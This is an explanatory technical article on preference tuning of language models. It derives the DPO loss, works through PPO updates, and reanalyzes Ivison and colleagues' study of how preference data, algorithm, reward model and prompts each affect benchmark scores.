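# How much preference data, reward models and optimization algorithms each contribute to alignment gains

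## How do DPO and PPO learn from preference data?

In preference tuning, developers train a language model on comparisons showing which of two responses to a prompt is better. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. Comparisons are useful at this stage partly because people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write a good one.

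Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, on preference data to score responses. They then have the language model generate new responses and adjust it toward those that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference data, without a reward model or new responses. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models with each method on the same preference data, and PPO performed slightly better. Because the methods differ in several ways, this result alone doesn't show which difference gave PPO its advantage.

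### Preference pairs and the reward model

DPO and PPO both start from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The labels can come from human annotators, another language model, or votes on web posts. OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes an influential use of human labels. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

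With that much disagreement, a model of preference has to deal in probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is a hidden score, the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, an annotator picks each with probability 50%. If one reward is higher by 1, the annotator picks that response with probability 73%, and if it is higher by 2, with probability 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The derivation of DPO depends on this property. Because the model gives each response a single score, it cannot represent circular preferences, in which people choose A over B, B over C and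 C over A.

To build an explicit reward model, developers usually take the SFT model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and minimize the Bradley–Terry loss over the set of pairs $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

$\phi$ stands for the network's weights. The loss is small when the network scores the chosen response clearly higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected response clearly higher.

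### The objective that both methods share

In this literature the language model under training goes by the name of policy, written $\pi_\theta$, because it is a distribution over responses to a prompt. The natural next step is to train the policy to earn as much reward as possible. Without some restraint this goes wrong. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, a reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and an unrestrained policy can drift away from them or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore subtract a cost for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model:

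$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. The KL divergence is an average over responses drawn from the current policy $\pi$, so estimating it requires sampling from $\pi$. PPO does this throughout training, but DPO never does.

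### Deriving the DPO loss

PPO improves this objective by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues started instead from the fact that it has an exact solution on paper. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, it can move into the denominator of the fraction, next to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The product $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all responses need not sum to 1. Dividing by their sum repairs this. The sum is the partition function:

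$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\log Z(x)$ then gives

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\right) - \log Z(x)\right]$$

The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, so only the KL term is left to minimize. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when its two distributions coincide, and so the best policy, $\pi^*$, satisfies

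$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 2.7 times what it was under the reference model.

Nobody can compute this policy directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. But the equation also works in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

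$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is identical for both responses, so it cancels, and the intractable sum disappears with it. What remains, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, is the implicit reward:

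$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket is the log-ratio, the logarithm of the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. For a single pair, DPO minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

and the full loss is the average of this over the set of pairs. It is the reward model loss again, with the implicit reward in the place of the separate network's score. DPO still fits a reward to the pairs, but the reward and the policy are now one network.

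Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution doesn't limit which preferences or best policies can be represented, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy, and each family of such rewards contains exactly one of the log-ratio form. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which no real network can do.

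### One pair, worked through

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that partway through training, with $\beta = 0.1$, a pair has these (invented) values:

| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −36 | −39 | −3 | −0.3 |

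The implicit reward margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. The policy's implied probability that an annotator would prefer the chosen response is σ(0.5) = 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2 = 0.693. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. For this pair, the weight has shrunk from 0.050 to 0.038, and it keeps shrinking as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

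The policy in the table still gives the rejected response about 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. This is possible because DPO's loss depends on how the policy has changed relative to the reference model, not on which response is now more likely. The loss can also fall when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. If the chosen response's log-probability had fallen to −44 and the rejected one's to −43, the log-ratios would be −2 and −7, and the margin and loss would still be 0.5 and 0.474. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO in practice lowers both probabilities and lowers the rejected one further. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which the pair does not label.

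The loss depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the log-probabilities in the table would give a loss of 0.079, and the pair would have little influence left on training. With $\beta = 0.01$, which Ivison and colleagues chose, the loss would be 0.668, barely below its starting value.

### One PPO step

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO with experiments on simulated robots and Atari games. To apply it to text, developers treat each token as an action and the text so far as the situation the policy responds to. The settings below come from Ivison and colleagues' runs.

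A step begins with a batch of 64 policy training prompts, which need no labels. The policy writes one response to each. The reward model then scores every complete response with a single number, and PPO assigns that number to the response's last token. Each token, including the last, also carries its own share of the KL penalty:

$$-\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

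The coefficient here is 0.05. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that, as a side effect, longer responses incur a larger total penalty, because the expected penalty at each token is never negative.

A single score for several hundred tokens is a crude signal, so PPO trains a further network, the value model, to predict from the prompt and a partial response how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is the reward that did follow minus this prediction. Take a response of three tokens with a score of 0.8 and KL terms of −0.01, +0.005 and −0.02. The reward from each token onward is 0.775, 0.785 and 0.780. If the value model predicted 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.9 before the third, the advantages are +0.275, +0.185 and −0.12. PPO will make the first two tokens more likely and the third less likely, even though the response as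 a whole scored well. Actual implementations use a smoothed version, generalized advantage estimation, with $V_t$ for the prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ for the token's reward:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, this reduces to the plain subtraction above. Ivison and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95, which gives the value model's predictions slightly more weight relative to the noisy outcome.

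The update itself compares the policy with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that wrote the responses:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token adds nothing more to the objective once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the update can still fully correct it. PPO also updates the value model toward the rewards just observed, then discards the responses and generates new ones for the next step.

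Clipping lets developers take several gradient steps on one batch without wrecking the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0. Its role in preference tuning can be much smaller. Ivison and colleagues took one gradient step per batch in their main runs. Under the definition above, the ratio is then exactly 1 at the moment of the update and the clip never acts, which leaves an ordinary policy gradient weighted by advantages. (Their written formula has the reference model in the denominator, where Schulman and colleagues have the old policy.)

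### What changes when PPO replaces DPO

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Implicit: log-ratio of policy to reference model | Explicit: a separate network |
| Responses | Fixed, often from other models | Fresh, from the current policy |
| Prompts | Only those with labelled pairs | Any, labelled or not |
| Update rule | One weight per pair, the same for every token | An advantage for each token, with clipping |
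| KL penalty | Acts only through responses in the dataset | Measured on fresh samples |
| Computation | Probabilities of existing text | Generation, scoring and a value model as well |

The form of the reward makes no difference when the assumptions behind DPO's derivation hold, because both methods then lead to the same policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) analyzes what happens when those assumptions fail. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy network cannot express the best policy, training a separate reward model and then applying reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases strictly better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage. If both are too limited, either method can do better. The methods can also differ when data is limited. In a task constructed for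 the paper, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order $k\log d/n$, up to smaller factors, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. This shows that two rewards fitted to the same pairs need not be equally good, though whether human preferences are sparse in this way is an empirical question.

PPO can train on prompts that have no preference labels. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT reward model on 33,000 prompts and then ran PPO on a separate set of 31,000 unlabelled prompts. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization experiment, PPO also had unlabelled Reddit posts that DPO did not use. Ivison and colleagues removed this difference from their main comparison by restricting PPO to the prompts in the preference dataset. Their PPO models still trained on newly generated responses, so PPO used more text than DPO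 with the same preference labels.

The objective behind both DPO and PPO includes the same KL penalty. Lambert describes $\beta$ as explicitly setting the KL distance in DPO, which is true of the ideal solution but can fail badly on finite data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove this in *The Importance of Online Data* with an example of three possible responses, only two of which the reference model ever produces. A policy can fit the implicit rewards of those two almost perfectly and still put some probability on the third, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The DPO loss does not prevent this, because the third response never occurs in the data. With PPO, the policy would eventually produce the third response and incur the penalty. For methods that sample from the policy during training in this way, Song and colleagues show that the divergence cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$, where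 $R'$ is the largest absolute reward the reward model can output.

HyPO applies the remedy by itself, keeping the DPO loss and the fixed pairs but adding a KL penalty measured on fresh, unscored responses. On Reddit summarization with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the alternative rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. At 2.8 billion parameters, that share rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. These are small models from 2024, and HyPO still scored below published PPO results on the same task. Even so, changing only one row of the table raised GPT-4's preference rate by four to six points, with the reward, labelled pairs and DPO loss unchanged.

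PPO takes much longer to train than DPO. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on about 60,000 pairs in 9 hours. PPO took three days, plus roughly ten hours to train the reward model, and more than 95% of PPO's training time went to generating responses. They ran DPO for three passes over the data with $\beta = 0.01$ and PPO for one pass with $\beta = 0.05$. Tuning each method separately is reasonable, since the best settings for one may not suit the other, but the results of a comparison then also depend on how well the researchers tuned each method.

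That may partly explain why early results favored DPO. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, while PPO summaries did so 57% of the time, even though PPO had additional prompts. For dialogue, they could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the untuned base model. The 2026 overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still links PPO's advantage to careful tuning and on-policy sampling, which means training on the current policy's own responses.

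The raw gap between DPO and PPO is therefore the net effect of at least six differences, some of which may offset each other. Attributing the gap to "the algorithm" is fine if the term covers all of these differences, but readers usually take it to mean the update rule. To isolate the effect of the update rule, an experimenter would have to give DPO the same reward model, prompts, fresh responses and KL penalty as PPO, then measure the remaining gap.

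## Which component mattered most when one study varied them all?

In a study of preference tuning posted in June 2024 and revised that October, Ivison and colleagues varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the policy training prompts, and tested every resulting model on the same benchmarks. They ranked the four components in that order of importance. For the overall score, data's lead over the algorithm is large and hard to dispute. For coding, the algorithm mattered almost as much as the data, and it moves ahead if a single dataset is dropped from the comparison.

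### The starting model and the tests

The main experiments all began from TÜLU 2 13B, an openly released SFT model that descends from Meta's Llama 2. The reward models started from TÜLU 2 as well. The 11 benchmarks fall into six categories:

| Category | Benchmarks | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects |
| Reasoning | GSM8k, Big Bench Hard | School math problems; a mix of harder reasoning tasks |
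| Coding | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | Whether at least one of ten attempted programs passes the tests |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Whether answers are both true and informative |
| Safety | ToxiGen, XSTest | Avoiding toxic text; refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones that resemble them |
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval 1 and 2, IFEval | How often an AI judge prefers the response; whether it meets checkable demands such as a minimum length |

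Ivison and colleagues averaged the benchmarks within each category and then averaged the six categories. TruthfulQA is the only benchmark in its category, so it counts for a sixth of the overall score, while IFEval is one of three in its category and counts for an eighteenth. TÜLU 2 scored 56.8 on this scale before any preference training. Ivison and colleagues report results from single runs because of the compute required, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two models could be chance.

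### How far the datasets differed

To compare datasets, they kept the algorithm fixed at DPO and trained the model separately on each of 14 datasets. Two are versions of UltraFeedback, a collection of model-written responses scored by GPT-4. The "overall" version ranks responses by a single score, and the "fine-grained" version ranks them by the average of several scores for separate qualities.

| Dataset | Source | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall |
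|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (fine-grained) | Synthetic | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback (overall) | Synthetic | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 57.2 |
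| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 57.2 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 56.9 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm (GPT-4) | Synthetic | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 56.9 |
| *No preference training* | – | – | *56.6* | *91.8* | *56.8* |
| AlpacaFarm (human) | Human | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
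| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |

The best of the 14 datasets beat the worst by 9.5 points, and three left the model worse than it started. The lowest scores were mostly due to a drop in safety. Chatbot Arena is a website where volunteers vote between two chatbots' answers, and Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Training on the 2024 votes cut the safety score by 33.7 points, which alone took 5.6 points off the overall score, while the other five categories rose slightly on average. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the gap between the best and worst shrinks to 4.8 points.

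The best-performing datasets mainly improved truthfulness and instruction following. The fine-grained version of UltraFeedback raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6, from 44.2 to 52.8. Factuality hardly changed with any dataset. All 14 models scored between 54.7 and 55.7, compared with 55.4 before preference tuning, so the tuning affected what the model knew far less than how it answered.

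Ivison and colleagues call this component the quality of the preference data, and their study of UltraFeedback subsets suggests that good preference labels matter more than strong models writing the responses. But the 14 datasets also differ greatly in size. The researchers cut the larger ones down to 60,908 pairs for the later comparison with PPO. When DPO was trained on the smaller StackExchange set, its overall score fell from 57.8 to 56.7 and its truthfulness score from 67.4 to 56.2. The overall score fell by 0.8 with Nectar and by 0.3 with HH-RLHF. "Data" in the ranking therefore covers quantity as well as quality, although quantity isn't enough, since training on 500,000 pairs from SHP-2 produced almost no gain.

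### DPO against PPO with the same labelled data

To compare DPO with PPO, Ivison and colleagues chose five datasets: the best one from each type of source, plus Nectar and Chatbot Arena 2023. They trained a model with each algorithm on each dataset, using the same data for PPO's reward model and prompts. Chatbot Arena had 20,465 pairs, and the other four datasets had 60,908 each. The category columns below show PPO's score minus DPO's.

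| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Gap | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (fine-grained) | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
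| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. That gap is small compared with the differences between datasets, but not compared with the overall gain from preference training. On average across the five datasets, DPO improved on the SFT model by 0.9 points and PPO by 1.6.

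PPO's average safety gain of 2.3 points over DPO comes entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO trailed DPO on safety by an average of 0.2 points. Training on Chatbot Arena lowered safety with both methods, since the SFT model had scored 91.8. The score fell about half as far with PPO as with DPO, and Ivison and colleagues do not explain why. In the other five categories, PPO trailed DPO on this dataset by an average of 0.9 points, so its overall lead there depends on safety alone.

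Much of the reasoning gain also comes from one dataset. Nectar supplied 5.4 of the 6.5 points gained across the five datasets, and without it the average gain drops from 1.3 points to about 0.3. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to work through math and reasoning problems step by step, even when the prompt contained no examples of this. They suggest that this step-by-step reasoning may explain the gain.

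Coding is the only category in which PPO outscored DPO on every dataset. The SFT model scored 45.1 in coding, while DPO models averaged 43.5 and PPO models 46.4, so more than half of the gap between the two methods comes from DPO lowering the score. On Nectar, DPO lowered it to 39.0, while PPO barely changed it.

PPO did worse on truthfulness with four of the five datasets. In instruction following, the average gap was only 0.1, but PPO models scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, so they must have lost about three points elsewhere in the category. The loss was probably on IFEval, the benchmark with checkable demands, because Ivison and colleagues report that PPO also tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1. Anyone who measured only AlpacaEval 2 would have found a much larger advantage for PPO. Soon after the study was published, one of its co-authors called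 the PPO models "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* and warned against trusting AlpacaEval scores blindly.

Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's average lead of 0.7 points over DPO is statistically significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test, which checks whether the average of several differences is reliably above zero. Running this test on the five rounded gaps in the table gives a p-value of about 0.04. But the result depends on the safety category. Without it, PPO's average lead falls to 0.35 points, PPO does worse than DPO on Chatbot Arena, and the p-value rises to about 0.4. Leaving out truthfulness instead nearly doubles PPO's lead, to 1.3 points.

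In an experiment on training speed, Ivison and colleagues list the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback with an overall score of 61.7 instead of 62.2, which would reduce PPO's lead on that dataset from 1.2 points to 0.7. If runs typically vary by half a point, the leads on HH-RLHF and Nectar mean little individually. There is reasonable evidence that PPO was better on average, but only weak evidence for any one dataset.

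### Changing the policy training prompts

Ivison and colleagues first tested different PPO prompts on a single skill, solving GSM8k math problems. They compared random prompts from UltraFeedback, math prompts from several chat datasets, and prompts from GSM8k's training set. The reward model, not an answer key, still scored the responses.

With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the GSM8k training prompts, the best model solved 62% of the test problems, against 46% for the SFT model. The prompts account for only part of this 16-point gain, because PPO with a reward model of the same size and the full set of UltraFeedback prompts reached 58%. Math prompts also helped only when the reward model could score the answers accurately. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, both sets of math prompts gave worse results than the UltraFeedback prompts. Ivison and colleagues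 suggest that this reward model generalized poorly to prompts unlike those in its training data.

The researchers then tried to improve the overall score. They used a larger TÜLU model to label prompts by topic and selected 20,000 math prompts and 20,000 code prompts. They mixed these with the UltraFeedback prompts and drew 60,908 at random to match the size of the original set. The overall score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of the four reward models they tried. Math and coding scores rose in some runs and fell in others.

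Because the total number of prompts was fixed, every added math or code prompt displaced another prompt, and Ivison and colleagues think this slightly hurt performance on other tasks. But they also found no further improvement when they added all the extra prompts to the full UltraFeedback set. Their explanation is that UltraFeedback's prompts are already diverse. If so, prompts ranked low partly because the starting set was good, and a developer with a narrower set might gain more from adding prompts.

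### From separate steps to a ranking

The main results form a path from the SFT model to the best model. *RLHF roundup* describes the steps in this order:

| Step | Overall score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 56.8 | |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 58.1 | +1.3 |
| Better data: DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +2.9 |
| Better algorithm: PPO on UltraFeedback | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| Larger reward model | 62.8 | +0.6 |
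| Mixed prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

Read this way, the ranking compares 2.9, 1.2, 0.6 and −0.4. The paper's conclusion gives the same order, but its abstract cites different figures: up to 8% from high-quality data, and up to 2.5% in math and 1.2% in general from PPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) repeats the comparison as 8% from better data against 2.5% from PPO. These two numbers aren't comparable. The 8% is an improvement in instruction following and truthfulness over the SFT model, which had no preference training, while the 2.5% is PPO's advantage over DPO in math. On the overall score, moving from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback adds 2.9 and moving from DPO to PPO adds 1.2, so the ratio is about 2.4 rather than 3.2. The 2026 paper also cites the study as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good, but in the five-dataset comparison, PPO's overall leads were largest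 on the best dataset and the worst.

The "algorithm" gain from 61.0 to 62.2 combines every difference between DPO and PPO, including any benefit of having an explicit reward model. The next step only replaces that reward model with a larger one, so it doesn't measure this benefit separately. In *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*, from his slides for a July 2024 talk, Lambert (2024) wrote, "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why."

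### Splitting the variation between data and algorithm

A path uses only a few of the available scores. The comparison of DPO and PPO contains ten models, one for each combination of five datasets and two algorithms, so it allows a stricter test of the first two places in the ranking. The test is an analysis of variance, which splits the variation in the ten scores into a part associated with the dataset, a part associated with the algorithm and a remainder. Ivison and colleagues did not run this analysis, so the figures below are a new calculation from their published, rounded scores.

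Write $v_{ij}$ for the score with dataset $i$ and algorithm $j$, $\mu$ for the mean of all ten scores, $d_i$ for the mean of the two scores on dataset $i$, and $a_j$ for the mean of the five scores with algorithm $j$. Each score is then a sum of four parts:

$$v_{ij} = \mu + (d_i - \mu) + (a_j - \mu) + e_{ij}, \qquad e_{ij} = v_{ij} - d_i - a_j + \mu$$

PPO on UltraFeedback has an overall score of 62.2, and the mean of all ten scores is 58.06. The two UltraFeedback models average 61.60, which is 3.54 above this mean, and the five PPO models average 58.40, which is 0.34 above it. Adding both differences to the mean gives 61.94, so PPO on UltraFeedback scored 0.26 higher than the separate averages would predict.

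Squaring each part and averaging over the ten models gives the variances, which add up exactly because the design is balanced:

$$\underbrace{4.31}_{\text{dataset}} + \underbrace{0.12}_{\text{algorithm}} + \underbrace{0.05}_{\text{remainder}} = \underbrace{4.48}_{\text{total}}$$

The dataset accounts for 96% of the variation and the algorithm for 3%, leaving a remainder of 1%. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) applies the same decomposition to three factors and treats the remainder as interaction. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) explains that factors interact when they act together, so that the best choice for one depends on the other. But with only one run for each combination, the remainder also includes random differences between runs, which the data can't separate from interaction.

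The same calculation for each category gives a more varied picture. The standard deviation shows how many points there were to explain.

| Score | Standard deviation (points) | Dataset | Algorithm | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.1 | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Factuality | 0.3 | 50% | 2% | 48% |
| Reasoning | 1.8 | 52% | 12% | 35% |
| Coding | 2.4 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| Truthfulness | 5.9 | 88% | 5% | 8% |
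| Safety | 8.2 | 89% | 2% | 9% |
| Instruction following | 2.6 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

For factuality, there is almost no variation to divide into shares. For truthfulness, safety and instruction following, the shares support the published ranking by a wide margin. In coding, the choice of algorithm explains nearly as much of the variation as the choice of dataset, and particular combinations of the two account for a fifth. In reasoning, the share from combinations is almost three times the algorithm's share, mainly because of PPO's large gain on Nectar. Saying that PPO improved reasoning by 1.3 points would therefore be misleading, because it implies that a developer could expect that gain on any dataset.

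Variance shares also exaggerate the gap between large and small effects, because variance is based on squared differences. The dataset means range from 55.3 to 61.6, a difference of 6.3 points, while the algorithm means differ by 0.7, a ratio of about nine to one. The ratio of their variances is 37 to one. On UltraFeedback, PPO added 1.2 points to DPO's gain of 4.2, so the algorithm's 3% share of variance doesn't mean that PPO delivers 3% of the achievable improvement.

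### Why importance has no single value

Each component's share of the variation depends on which alternatives the researchers included. Removing Nectar from the coding comparison reverses the order, with the algorithm then explaining 44% of the variation and the dataset 38%. This happens because Nectar had the lowest coding average of the five datasets, and the other four have more similar averages.

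For the overall score, the ranking stays the same under this kind of change. Without the best and worst datasets, the variance between datasets falls by about 90%, from 4.31 to 0.40, but its share of the variance only falls to 91%. This is because PPO's advantage was also largest on those two datasets, so removing them also reduces the algorithm's variance. Without the safety category, the dataset still explains about 95% of the variance.

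Data's lead comes partly from the study comparing good and bad datasets but only two algorithms, both with settings that had worked well in pilot runs. In those pilots, PPO sometimes collapsed entirely when Ivison and colleagues trained it for more than one pass over the prompts. They did not screen the datasets for good results, and training on three of the 14 gave worse results than no preference training. If they had counted badly tuned PPO as a third algorithm, the algorithm's share would have been higher.

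The same problem arises in research on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial case with two settings, each of which adds exactly one point when it has the right value. One has two possible values and the other has more. If the second has ten, and all values are equally likely, the first setting's contribution has a variance of 0.25 and the second's has a variance of 0.09. The first therefore appears to explain 74% of the variation, though both are equally useful to tune.

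Wever and colleagues propose to measure instead how much performance could improve if a developer tuned one component and left the rest at a baseline. In the comparison of DPO and PPO, the answer depends on the baseline. Starting from DPO on HH-RLHF, switching to the best of the five datasets adds 3.2 points and switching to PPO adds 0.1. Starting from DPO on UltraFeedback, no other dataset in the study helps, and PPO adds 1.2. Data therefore matters most for a developer with mediocre data, while one who already uses the best available dataset has only the algorithm left to improve, unless someone builds a better dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes such a dataset, a mixture of existing ones that outperforms larger individual datasets under DPO. Because that work keeps the training procedure fixed, it supports the value of better data but doesn't rank data against the algorithm.

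The order of the changes matters too. Suppose a developer wants to go from DPO on Nectar to PPO on UltraFeedback, which raises the coding score from 39.0 to 47.7. There are two routes:

| Route | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Data, then algorithm | UltraFeedback: +6.9 | PPO: +1.8 |
| Algorithm, then data | PPO: +6.6 | UltraFeedback: +2.1 |

Whichever change comes first accounts for most of the gain, because either one alone recovers most of the loss that DPO on Nectar had caused. In the move from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback, however, the two changes reinforce each other in their effect on the overall score. PPO adds 0.1 if it comes before the change of dataset and 1.2 if it comes after. The table of steps above puts PPO second, the order that favors it.

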